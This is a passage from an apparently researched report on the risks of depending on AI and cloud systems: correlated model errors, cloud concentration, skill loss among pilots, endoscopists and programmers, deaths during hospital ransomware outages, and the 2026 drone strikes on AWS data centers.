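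Suppose a hospital checks one model's answers with another, and both are wrong at once in 5% of cases (an invented figure). If they give the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, then in 3% of all cases staff will see no disagreement to warn them of the error. The experiments used test questions and résumé screening, so wrong answers could match at a quite different rate in a real emergency.

### Are large providers safer anyway?

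Large providers probably fail less often than most organizations' own servers, as their defenders argue. An AWS customer that lost all service for the whole October 2025 outage, and had no other outage that year, still had service 99.8% of the time. Maersk and UNFI each needed ten days or more to restore their own networks, although attackers caused those failures. Good comparisons are scarce, partly because few companies publish accounts of their own server failures, as AWS does for its major outages.

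But a lower failure rate can come with larger failures. Imagine 100 clinics, with neighbors able to take the patients of up to ten closed ones. If each clinic runs its own server and loses it on 2% of days, independently of the others, an average of two are closed on any day, and more than ten almost never close together. If all 100 move to one cloud region that fails on 0.5% of days, the average drops to half a clinic. But on nearly two days a year, all 100 close and their patients have nowhere to go. (These figures are invented, and they assume that a clinic can't open without its server.)

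Concentration lowers risk when failures are small and people can get help elsewhere, and raises it when a failure also cuts off that help. The same applies to disasters. If a flood hits a clinic's town, it may destroy the clinic's own server while a cloud region 500 miles away keeps running, so the clinic is better off in the cloud if its connection survives. If the flood hits the cloud region instead, the clinic is better off with its own server.

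## Do people lose the skills they would need if AI stopped?

People who work with automation seem to lose some of the skills they would need without it, and thinking skills fade faster than manual skills. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why this would happen in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and cockpits.

### Bainbridge's argument

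Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to specify, which are mostly routine. The operator is left to watch the machine and take over when it can't handle a situation.

Taking over requires skills that people maintain through practice. An experienced operator can move an industrial process to a new setting smoothly with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. After a long spell of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner. Knowledge of the process fades too, because people recall best what they use often.

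An operator who has to take over from a machine within a minute also has little time to learn what the process has been doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for it. The machine has usually handed over control because something is wrong, so the operator needs more skill than on an average day.

Watching a computer do a task is a poor substitute for doing it. Even highly motivated people can't stay focused for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens, and no one can check a computer's decisions in real time when it processes more factors, and does so faster, than a person can.

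The loss of skills may stay hidden for years, because the first people to supervise an automated plant used to run it by hand. Bainbridge described such plants as "riding on" the skills of these former manual operators, which later operators would not have. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the fewest chances to practice.

Losing AI in a disaster would be harder to cope with in one respect than the takeovers Bainbridge had in mind, in which operators took back only the cases the machine couldn't handle. When a data center fails, people have to do all the work, including the routine cases, and also deal with the unusual cases the disaster creates.

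### Airline pilots

Bainbridge offered reasoning and examples but few measurements. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying time.

The pilots' hand-flying skills held up fairly well, though only two of the 16 said they practiced at least sometimes with all the aids off. During arrivals, they strayed from an assigned altitude 10% of the time when flying by hand and 2% of the time on autopilot, and they almost never left their course.

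The researchers then took away the flight computer, which tracks the plane's position and steps through the planned route. The pilots had to navigate by older radio beacons, which none of them still practiced using. Nearly all could tune the equipment and reach the beacon. But seven misjudged the point where a pilot must abandon the landing if the runway isn't in sight, and six flew the wrong heading afterward. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error.

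The pilots had even more trouble with faulty instruments. The researchers had secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures. When the altimeter went wrong, all 16 pilots remarked on it, but 12 still drifted off their altitude. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 pilots flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, and half of the 16 did so at least four times.

The experiment had no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation, so it can't show by itself that automation caused the errors. A 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues cite partly fills this gap. Researchers trained pilots to proficiency, kept them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots' control of the aircraft had barely declined, but their ability to recall procedures, picture their position and recognize abnormal situations was significantly worse.

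This kind of weakness contributed to the crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 in San Francisco on July 6, 2013. The radio signal that guides planes down to the runway at the right angle was out of service, so the crew had to judge the descent by eye. The pilot believed the autothrottle, which controls engine power, would hold the plane's speed, but an earlier mode change had left it inactive. The plane slowed, nobody in the cockpit reacted in time, and it hit a seawall short of the runway. Three of the 307 people aboard died.

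The crew lacked practice without the automation and also misunderstood the automation they still had. The simulator pilots had similar trouble. When they abandoned a landing and steered by hand, they missed their assigned speed 12 times out of 32 with the autothrottle on, but only twice out of 32 when they controlled the power themselves. A disaster that removes some AI tools and leaves others running could cause the same confusion.

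### Colonoscopy

The best-known medical evidence comes from Poland. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four clinics that began using AI in late 2021 to spot growths in the bowel. The clinics used the AI only on some days, so the researchers could compare examinations done without it in the three months before it arrived and the three months after.

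Before the doctors started using AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). Afterward, when they worked without AI, they found one in 22.4% (145 of 648). If AI use caused the whole drop, they were missing adenomas in about a fifth of the patients in whom they would once have found them. All the doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

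But the study was observational and did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, and the clinics used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, raised the heavier workload as a possible cause in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025).

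The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex and still found a drop in detection rates. But they had no record of how long the doctors spent looking, and they didn't know why over a third of the patients had come. Detection rates also fell most at the clinics where they had been highest, which can happen by chance when an unusually good period ends.

With the AI on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the 28.4% they found before they had AI. A change in patients or workload could have lowered detection rates both with and without the AI after its introduction, but so could doctors becoming less attentive.

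Lack of practice is an unlikely explanation, because the doctors still did hundreds of examinations without AI in those three months. If AI was the cause, it probably affected their attention more than their ability to recognize adenomas, and their attention might recover quickly once they knew the AI was gone. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per examination didn't change.

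### Programming

The evidence on cause and effect is stronger for programming, where researchers have run randomized trials, but these trials test whether people learn new skills, not whether they lose skills they already had. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a trial at Anthropic with 52 programmers. All had to complete two tasks with Trio, a set of tools for writing programs that do several things at once. None had used Trio before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

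The AI users scored about 50% and the others about 65%. The gap was 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15%, though the paper gives it as 17%. AI users finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The gap was widest in debugging, which means finding and explaining errors. Programmers would badly need that skill if AI wrote their code and then became unavailable.

In two pilot studies for the trial, between a quarter and a third of the participants told to work without AI used it anyway, so the researchers changed platforms and checked screen recordings.

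Scores varied widely with how people used the assistant. Four programmers who had it write everything averaged 39%, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%, about the same as the group without AI. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the second group may have scored higher because they were more curious. Anthropic adds in its summary of the trial that a quiz taken right after the task may not predict what programmers know later.

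Two later experiments with students had similar results. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a small web game, some with an agent that edited their code and others with a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. The agent users built better games but scored much lower on questions about their own code. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students with AI scored 89% on a coding assessment and those without it scored 69%. In a later test, 12 of the 29 AI users couldn't recall a single line they had submitted, compared with one of the 26 others.

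Balepur and colleagues then asked all the students to add features to their games without the agent. The students who had used it did slightly better, apparently because they started from more complete code. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse. An outage leaves AI's past work in place, so a team could get through the first days on good code that it only partly understands. The team would have more trouble as the code needed changing.

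The effect also appears outside programming, though it can be small. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, let people solve fraction problems with AI for several minutes and then removed it without warning. In their second experiment, with 585 people, those who had been given AI solved 71% of the remaining problems, compared with 77% for those who had worked without it. Their first experiment found a much wider gap, but more of the weaker participants probably dropped out of the group without AI, which would exaggerate the gap.

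### Three kinds of loss

The pilots who could no longer navigate by radio beacon had lost a skill they once learned, which is called deskilling. The programmers who let AI write their Trio code never learned Trio. Some researchers call this never-skilling, and it may be harder to notice because nobody's performance declines.

An organization can also lose an ability when experienced people leave and written procedures lapse, even if the remaining staff have kept all their own skills. It also loses knowledge that nobody wrote down, such as why a system is built the way it is or which alarms are usually false. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, argues that AI can hide this loss, because work keeps arriving on time while fewer people understand it. The paper is a conceptual argument with no new data, but the mechanism is plausible because managers track output every week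 and seldom test whether anyone could repair the system without AI.

| Loss | What would restore the ability | Likely time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deskilling | Practice | Days to weeks for simple skills, perhaps months for complex judgment |
| Never-skilling | Full training, with someone to teach it | Months for a narrow task, years for a profession |
| Organizational loss | Former staff and rewritten procedures | Weeks if those people can return, years if they can't |

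The times in the table are estimates. Research on skill decay supports the first row best.

### How fast skills fade and return

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) combined 457 reports on skills that involve some physical action. Without practice, people lost half the accuracy they had gained in training after about six and a half months, and half the speed after about 13 months. Someone out of practice may therefore work at nearly the old pace but make many more mistakes, which a supervisor watching only the pace would miss.

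Consistent with the pilots' results, *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) had already found that mental skills fade faster than physical ones. After more than a year without practice, the average loss was 1.4 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical person would then do worse than about 92% of freshly trained people.

Some medical skills fade much faster than others. According to the review *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia*, emergency airway skills decline within four to six months of training, while skill at inserting dialysis catheters lasts over a year. Most studies of such skill loss test beginners, and people who have done a job for 20 years probably forget more slowly.

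Relearning can be much faster than learning. Schildt, Pohjola and colleagues (2026), in *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, retested 25 medical students a year after an eight-hour course in stitching under magnification. Their median time on a test task had risen from 28.5 to 34.1 minutes, and their errors from 42 to 56. When they tried again after a short break, they were as fast as they had been after the course, but the quality of their work had recovered only partly. Some of the improvement may have been warming up, and the task was simple, so complex judgment could take much longer to return.

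People who never learned a skill would have to learn it from scratch if AI stopped, and the people who could teach them eventually retire. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, warns that if companies stop hiring junior developers now, they will have no senior ones in five to ten years. That is an extreme case, since some companies will keep hiring. But a similar delay between the cut in hiring and the shortage is realistic in any profession where people learn by doing easier work first, and AI often takes over that easier work.

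These invented figures illustrate how the mix of staff affects a ten-person department's recovery when AI stops. Veterans who learned the work before AI can produce 60% of their old output on the first day without it and all of it after a month's practice. Newcomers who have only worked with AI can produce 10% of a veteran's old output on the first day and 20% after a month.

| Staff | Output on day one | Output after a month |
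| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten veterans | 60% | 100% |
| Five veterans, five newcomers | 35% | 60% |
| Ten newcomers | 10% | 20% |

The department may look the same from outside in all three rows, with ten people and normal output while the AI works. As veterans retire, though, a one-month outage becomes a setback that practice can no longer fix. These figures compare output with what ten veterans once produced by hand, so the shortfall is larger if AI has also increased the volume of work, as in the earlier example of order planners.

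### Does worse unaided performance matter?

Some skills are no longer worth keeping. Few people need to navigate by the stars, and Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of their quiz partly because they expect remembering exact syntax to matter less. But the case for dropping a skill depends on how the tool that replaces it can fail. Pocket calculators made long division by hand mostly unnecessary, and they break one at a time, whereas a cloud-based model can stop for all its users at once.

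AI can also teach. In the fractions experiment by Liu, Christian and colleagues, people who said they had used AI for hints later solved 76% of problems without it, about the same as people who had never had it. But 61% of the AI group had mostly taken answers, and they solved 65%. These people too chose their own approach, so the difference in scores may not be due to how they used AI.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarizes a trial with about 1,000 high school students. The trial found that unrestricted GPT-4 raised math practice scores by 48% but lowered scores on later exams taken without AI by 17%. A version designed as a tutor reduced the harm but didn't eliminate it.

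Incentives may determine whether people keep practising their skills or hand the practice over to AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming contest site. Signs of handing practice over to AI were associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those linked to elite contests that forbid AI. The contests may have selected people who were already learning well, or the prospect of competing without AI may have encouraged people to learn well. Most workplaces don't test people's skills without AI. In a survey reported in *Evolving with AI* (2026), 61% of developers said their reliance on AI tools had grown since they adopted them, and 15% said it had fallen. The growth in reliance could be due to better tools as easily as to fading skills.

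Critics can also accept all the evidence and reply that worse unaided performance matters only if people will have to work unaided. Colonoscopy shows how strong this reply can be. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomized trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. Assume that using AI also lowers detection by 6 points whenever doctors work without it, as the Polish figures might suggest. If q is the share of examinations done without AI, then AI still increases detection overall as long as 8.1 × (1 − q) is greater than 6 × q, which is true until q reaches 57%.

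The trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI, because using it on other days may already have weakened the skills of the doctors who worked without it in the trials. If this lost skill accounts for 6 of the 8.1 points, the true gain is only 2.1 points, and the break-even share drops to 26%, meaning patients would lose out on average only if AI were missing from more than 26% of examinations. Real outages affect a far smaller share, and a clinic can postpone most colonoscopies for a week.

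The reply is weaker for work that can't wait, such as resuscitating a patient or balancing a power grid, and for work where people achieve almost nothing without AI. An average over many ordinary days also gives little weight to a rare disaster in which thousands of organizations lose AI at once. People also need some of these skills while AI is working, to notice when it is wrong. For example, a programmer who can't debug without AI will struggle to catch mistakes in code that AI wrote.

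### What nobody has measured

Apparently no study has removed AI from a whole hospital department, control room or software team for weeks and recorded what happened to its output. The experiments last minutes or hours, and most participants work alone. A team might do better than its members' individual scores suggest, because someone who remembers the old method can teach the rest, and the others can take simpler tasks. It might also do worse because, as Bainbridge pointed out, the supervisor an operator calls for help may be out of practice too.

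Maersk's ten days without IT come closest to such a test, but its staff still had their skills when they lost their computers. In a disaster lasting months, people would also be tired, some would be sick or absent, and the work would have changed.

Researchers also know little about the effects of long-term AI use. The colonoscopy study covered three months of exposure to AI and the fractions experiments covered about 15 minutes, but many people entering work now may use AI for their whole careers. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes limits in the two main sources of evidence: controlled studies can measure whether people gain skills, but only in small groups, and usage records cover millions of people but mostly show them using skills they already have.

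The programming trials by Shen and Tamkin and by Balepur and colleagues also used GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are far weaker than the agents that programmers use in late 2026. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, because some of their participants seemed to learn while working out what to ask, and agents require less of that. But a programmer who supervises agents all day may gain other skills that help in an outage, such as breaking a large job into parts, and the quizzes didn't test those.

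## What have hospital outages done to patients?

In the United States, older patients who were in a hospital when ransomware shut down its computers became about a third more likely to die there. Ransomware is software that locks an organization's files until it pays. Attackers have hit so many hospitals that researchers can count the deaths, so hospitals offer some of the best evidence on how people are harmed when a service loses its digital systems. But these attacks disable far more than AI, so only part of that evidence applies to losing AI alone.

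### What a hospital loses

A hospital's record system stores each patient's history, drugs and allergies, and carries doctors' orders to the pharmacy, the laboratory and the scanner. When it fails, a nurse may not know which drugs a patient had that morning, and a pharmacist gets no automatic warning that two drugs clash. In May 2024, a cyberattack hit Ascension, a chain of 120 hospitals. Its president later told the United Nations Security Council that nurses had searched through paper backups for patient records, and that imaging teams couldn't quickly send new scans to surgeons (summarized in American Hospital Association, 2024). A hospital that can't cope may also ask ambulances to go elsewhere, which is called diversion.

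Some harms from hospital outages are harder to foresee. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 studies from 13 countries, along with Reddit posts by patients and staff. A French hospital canceled operations because it could no longer verify which instruments it had sterilized. Cancer doctors had to reconstruct chemotherapy doses from memory. If staff missed an allergy when a patient was admitted, they were unlikely to catch it later on the ward. On Reddit, staff described broken pagers and locked doors during emergencies, and wards that gave patients bells and whistles in place of call buttons. Nobody can verify those posts, but they cover problems that staff may hesitate to report at work, and some staff said they feared losing their jobs.

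### How a hospital runs on paper

Hospitals call the switch to paper a downtime procedure. Plans differ, but many follow roughly the same course.

In the first hour, a manager confirms that the whole system is down and tells the wards to stop waiting for it. Each ward takes out blank forms and a backup copy of its patients' records, either printed or on a computer kept off the main network. The copy may be several hours old, so nurses have to ask each other which drugs patients have had since.

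Over the next few hours, doctors write orders by hand and runners carry them to the pharmacy and the laboratory. Laboratory staff report urgent results by phone and send the rest on paper. Pharmacists check for dangerous drug combinations themselves. Radiologists may have to walk to the scanner to see an image. Managers postpone operations that can wait and decide whether to divert ambulances.

By the second day, the backup copy of patient records is badly out of date. New patients arrive with no history on file, so staff call relatives, family doctors and pharmacies. The paper charts grow thicker and nobody can search them. When the computers return, someone has to type in everything that happened during the outage, and until that is done, doctors must check both the computer and the paper.

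These procedures suit outages of hours or a few days, but after a successful cyberattack, hospitals rely on them for an average of more than 24 days, according to the commentary *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*.

### Deaths in attacked hospitals

*Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) is the most detailed study of deaths. It matches ransomware attacks from 2016 to 2021 with claims to Medicare, the US public insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over. An earlier draft by McGlave and colleagues covers 74 attacks on 163 hospitals. It compares the attacked hospitals with others in the same state but in a different referral area, so that diverted patients would not distort the results.

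*The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) reports in its published abstract that patient volume fell by 17% to 24% in the first week of an attack and recovered within three weeks. By this measure, a hospital's dependence on all its computers together is about 20%, close to the figures for Maersk and UNFI. If the shortfall is 20% in the first week, 10% in the second and zero after that, the hospital loses 0.2 × 7 + 0.1 × 7 = 2.1 service-days, about the same as Maersk.

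The drop in patient numbers doesn't measure the worst harm, which fell on people already in the hospital when the attack began. The researchers focused on these patients because the hospital had admitted them before it knew about the attack. Patients in the hospital on any given date tend to be sicker than average, because longer stays are more likely to include that date. To adjust for this, the researchers calculated how much higher the death rate was among these patients than among those discharged in the weeks before the attack, then subtracted the same difference at unattacked hospitals.

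Neprash and colleagues found that an attack added 1.27 percentage points to an in-hospital death rate of about 3.7%, an increase of 34%. When they used hospitals that were attacked later as the comparison, it added 1.40 points, an increase of 38%. These estimates amount to roughly one extra death for every 70 to 80 patients. The first estimate has a wide margin of error, from about 0.4 to 2.1 points, or an increase of 11% to 57%. Excluding the two largest attacks lowers that estimate only slightly, to 1.15 points.

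The earlier draft had a smaller main estimate, 0.77 points, and found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of leaving the hospital. If the 30-day figure includes deaths in the hospital, as it seems to, some patients may have died only a few weeks sooner than they otherwise would have, or in the hospital instead of at home. The 30-day figure may also be too noisy to show a real increase.

According to Straw and colleagues, the published study estimates 69 to 76 deaths among Medicare patients over the six years, or about one per attack. The estimate leaves out younger patients, and probably also people who died because their ambulance had to drive farther.

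The draft contains some clues about how the harm arises. Hospitals treated fewer patients during attacks, though clinical staffing didn't change noticeably. Outpatient imaging revenue fell the most, by 44% in the first week. In the 31 attacks where news reports described diverted ambulances or delayed care, in-hospital deaths rose by 36% to 55%.

### How harm spreads to neighbors

On May 1, 2021, ransomware hit a San Diego health system whose four hospitals handled about a quarter of the region's inpatients. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) studied two nearby hospitals whose computers worked normally throughout.

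| Two neighboring emergency departments | Four weeks before | Four weeks of attack | Four weeks after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visits per day | 218 | 251 | 239 |
| Ambulance arrivals | 1,741 | 2,354 | 1,920 |
| Median wait for a room | 21 minutes | 31 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Patients who left without being seen | 158 | 360 | 260 |
| Confirmed strokes | 22 | 47 | 28 |
| Median time from arrival to stroke scan | 19 minutes | 18 minutes | 20 minutes |

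Confirmed strokes more than doubled, but stroke patients got their scans as fast as before. The hospitals apparently prioritized their most urgent cases while other patients waited longer or gave up. Visits stayed above their earlier level after the attack, so part of the increase may have had another cause.

Cardiac arrest patients seem to have done worse. In *Ransomware Cyberattack Associated With Cardiac Arrest Incidence and Outcomes*, Pham, Loo and colleagues (2024) looked at people who arrived at the same two hospitals after their hearts had stopped elsewhere. The share who survived with good brain function fell from 40% (4 of 10 patients) before the attack to 4.5% (1 of 22) during it, then recovered. With only ten patients, the true rate before the attack could have been anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The researchers also lacked complete records of ambulance times and of whether bystanders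 had attempted resuscitation. Longer ambulance trips and crowded emergency rooms could both explain a real drop, but this study can't establish that there was one.

### Where the studies disagree

Neprash and colleagues found no significant rise in deaths at other hospitals in the same area. Their estimate was 0.13 points, which could easily be due to chance. This doesn't rule out the San Diego result, because they averaged over all patients already admitted to those hospitals, while Pham and colleagues studied a small group for whom a delay of minutes can be fatal. The San Diego attack was also unusually large for its region.

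The studies also differ on when the disruption was worst. Abouk and Powell (2024), in *Ransomware Attacks, ED Visits and Inpatient Admissions in Targeted and Nearby Hospitals*, examined eight attacks in California. According to Healthcare Dive, emergency visits and admissions at the attacked hospitals fell by more than 8% in the first week and more than 16% in the second. The national study, by contrast, found the deepest drop in the first week. With only eight attacks in the California study, a few slow recoveries could explain the difference. Fierce Healthcare's *Hospital ransomware attacks spike volumes at nearby EDs, study finds* reports that nearby emergency departments had up to 7% more visits.

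In May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware attack infected 34 of the trusts that run National Health Service hospitals in Britain. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found that admissions at infected trusts fell by 6% in the week of the attack, and it found no rise in deaths. But it counted only deaths in emergency departments, which average 0.3 per trust per day. The margin of error was about 0.1 in either direction, so the study could have missed an increase of a third, roughly what Neprash and colleagues later found among inpatients. The attack was also short, because a security researcher stopped its spread the evening it began.

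### Synnovis, 2024

Hospitals can also lose a vital service while their own computers keep working. Synnovis runs laboratories for hospitals and family doctors in southeast London. On June 3, 2024, a criminal group called Qilin attacked it with ransomware, which slowed blood tests for hospitals. The attack disrupted more than 10,000 appointments, according to the BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death*. HSJ, a British health service magazine, reports that hospitals also canceled more than a thousand operations.

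One patient at King's College Hospital died unexpectedly during the ransomware attack. The hospital trust's investigation found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result, according to The Record's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death, says Britain's NHS*. The patient might therefore have died even with a prompt result. The Independent reports that health officials confirmed the attack harmed 170 patients.

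This was a common-mode failure, because several hospital trusts, two mental health trusts and family doctors in six boroughs relied on one laboratory company. A diagnostic AI that many hospitals rent from one supplier could fail in the same way.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

The security company CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that monitors computers for intruders. On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a Falcon update with a programming error. Because Falcon runs deep inside Windows, the error crashed the whole computer, often again after a restart. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within an hour and a half, but about 8.5 million machines had already crashed, according to the law and policy journal Just Security.

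A computer that keeps crashing usually can't stay online long enough to download a repair, so technicians had to go to many of the machines one at a time, start them in a restricted mode and delete the faulty file. Suppose, for illustration, that a hospital has 10,000 affected computers and each takes 15 minutes to fix. The repairs would take 2,500 hours of work, or 50 hours for 50 technicians working without a break.

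Some hospitals lost access to patient records and canceled elective surgery. Airlines canceled thousands of flights, and some banks, factories and ports had to stop work. Just Security cites an estimate of $5.4 billion in direct losses for the 500 largest US companies.

A year later, *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) estimated how many US hospitals the failure had reached. The researchers were already scanning hospitals' internet addresses every few hours to detect ransomware attacks. On July 19 they detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals, or 34%. Chance faults can't explain most of these disruptions, because the researchers normally recorded about six failures a day in the connections that share patient records, and they recorded 128 that day.

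The team identified 1,098 disrupted services and judged that 239 affected patients directly, including systems for viewing scans and monitoring unborn babies. More than half of the 1,098 were irrelevant to care or impossible to identify. Most hospitals recovered within six hours, but about 8% took more than two days.

This method can't detect whether staff found a way around a failure or whether any patient was harmed. The sample also covered only users of Epic, a widely used record system. Still, the study shows that one faulty update can disrupt about a third of a large group of hospitals at once. In a ransomware attack, nearby hospitals usually keep working, but the damage lasts for weeks. If an outage spread as widely as CrowdStrike's and lasted as long as one caused by ransomware, hospitals would have far fewer places to send patients.

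### From records to AI

Losing records removes information, which paper can carry for some days. Losing AI removes judgment or labor, which only trained people can replace.

In an invented example, a hospital takes 300 scans a day and employs four radiologists, who can each read 75 a day with AI or 40 without it. If the AI fails, they can read only 160 a day between them, and after a week 980 scans are waiting. Keeping up without AI would take eight radiologists. In San Diego, clinicians said the disruption was worst in the first two weeks, before hospitals had found ways to work around it. A labor shortage may instead get worse over time as the backlog grows and staff tire, unless the hospital can borrow staff or ration the work.

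Hospital staff already rely on computers for some judgments. Straw and colleagues note that intensive care staff often use computers to calculate doses and interpret trends, which raises the risk of drug errors during downtime. They also report that Neprash and colleagues found a larger rise in deaths among intensive care patients. This is consistent with the idea that losing the computers' help with judgments is especially dangerous, but intensive care patients are also the sickest, so missing information would harm them most too.

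Losing only AI would probably do much less harm in 2026 than these attacks did, because medicine does not yet depend on it much. The harm would be greater where doctors work less well without the tool, as the Polish colonoscopy study suggested they can.

When a hospital loses access to its electronic records, it can also lose the AI tools that depend on them. A model that predicts which patients will deteriorate needs their latest test results, and it can't work from a paper chart. The death figures from 2016 to 2021 could therefore understate the harm of an attack today, unless better preparation has offset hospitals' greater dependence on these systems.

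### What kept deaths down

The WannaCry and CrowdStrike outages were short for most hospitals. In the longer ransomware attacks, hospitals usually had power and outside specialists, as Maersk and UNFI did, but a flood or earthquake could cut off both. Cyberattacks don't injure people directly, so hospitals faced roughly their usual number of patients with fewer tools. A regional disaster would bring in more patients and also take away tools.

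Staff experience with paper records probably helped too, though the studies didn't measure it. Most US hospitals adopted electronic records only in the 2010s, so many nurses and doctors working between 2016 and 2021 had once worked without them. In a regional disaster, some of these people would be unable to get to work. Others are retiring, and many of the younger staff who replace them have never run a ward on paper.

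Neighboring hospitals may have helped patients most. McGlave and colleagues found that total emergency visits in an attacked hospital's area hardly changed, because other hospitals took nearly everyone it turned away. A regional disaster could remove this help by reducing capacity at all the hospitals at once.

Rural patients have less of this protection even in ordinary times. *What happens to rural hospitals during a ransomware attack?* (2024) found that admissions fell by similar amounts at attacked rural and urban hospitals, 15% and 17% respectively, but the closest unaffected hospital was four to seven times farther from the rural hospitals, in both distance and travel time. Neprash is now leading a study of attacks on rural hospitals and hospitals that serve many poor patients (McDill, 2026, *New study to examine the effects of ransomware attacks*).

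## What happens when data centers and undersea cables are attacked?

In 2026, drones damaged machines in data centers, first in the Gulf and then in Russia. Technicians couldn't just wipe the damaged machines and start again, as they can after a ransomware attack on a hospital. Most users got service back within weeks because companies moved their work to undamaged sites, but the damaged sites needed many months of repair, and some of the data on them is permanently lost.

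### The Gulf, March 2026

At the start of March 2026, Iran began striking Gulf states that host American military bases, in retaliation for a US-Israeli campaign against it. Drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed close enough to a third in Bahrain to damage it. According to the notice AWS sent customers that week, preserved in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), the strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted their power, and water from fire suppression caused further damage in some places.

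AWS divides its UAE region into three availability zones. The strikes badly impaired two of them, mec1-az2 and mec1-az3. The third, mec1-az1, kept running, though some of its services faltered because they relied on the other two.

TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that losing two zones at once defeated the usual recovery plans because those plans use the zones as backups for one another. Many databases keep three copies, one in each zone, and accept changes only while a majority of the copies can reach each other. This rule prevents two halves of a broken network from recording contradictory changes, but it also means a database can stop accepting changes even though one copy is intact. MongoDB, a database company whose service runs partly on AWS, told customers they could get such a database working again by adding copies in another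 region.

On March 2, AWS expected recovery to take "at least a day", but by April 30 it expected several months, according to MongoDB's log of the disruption, *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026).

The disruption in Bahrain got worse after the first strike. On March 2, only one zone there had a problem, and MongoDB believed its customers' databases and backups in the region were still working. By March 26, customers could no longer modify those databases. By April 1, the databases had stopped, and customers could not move them or restore them from backups held there. Customers had about three weeks in which they could still leave the region, and those who waited for repairs missed it.

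### What AWS could not restore

AWS announced the permanent losses on September 15, but later accounts differ on what was lost. The Associated Press and the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, both describe data lost at two of the three damaged facilities. AWS wrote in its UAE notice, reproduced in StatusGator's *Monitoring Dashboard*, that it could not recover anything held only in mec1-az2, one of its three UAE zones, and was still working on the other two, mec1-az1 and mec1-az3. By September, AWS's list of affected zones also included the one that had been working normally in March.

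The loss in Bahrain covers the whole AWS region. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, quotes the second notice, in which AWS gave up on recovering anything stored only there. Damage had spread across several availability zones and, in AWS's words, "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand". AWS promised another update on Bahrain in early 2027.

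AWS has not published how much data was permanently lost or how many customers were affected, according to CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss*. AWS does say that most customers resumed operations in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy. The permanent losses therefore fell on customers whose only copy was at the sites that were hit.

### Banks and payments

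On Monday, March 2, customers of several UAE banks could not use phone or online banking. *Phone banking and digital apps of some UAE banks disrupted* (Khan, 2026) lists Emirates NBD, Emirates Islamic, First Abu Dhabi Bank and Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank (ADCB). According to IBTimes UK's *Amazon AWS Data Centres Hit by Iranian Drone Strikes*, the payment companies Alaan and Hubpay and the ride-hailing and delivery app Careem also had outages. ADCB sent people with urgent business to its branches. The branches were a fallback, but a poor one for laborers who receive their wages and send money home by phone.

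ADCB restored its digital banking after 48 hours, and its corporate platforms kept working throughout. The bank did not give a cause, and *ADCB restores digital banking services after 48 hour disruption* (The National, 2026) could not establish whether the AWS fire was to blame. A week later, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) attributed outages in banking, payments and deliveries across the region to the strikes. The timing makes this link likely for most of the companies but doesn't prove it for each bank.

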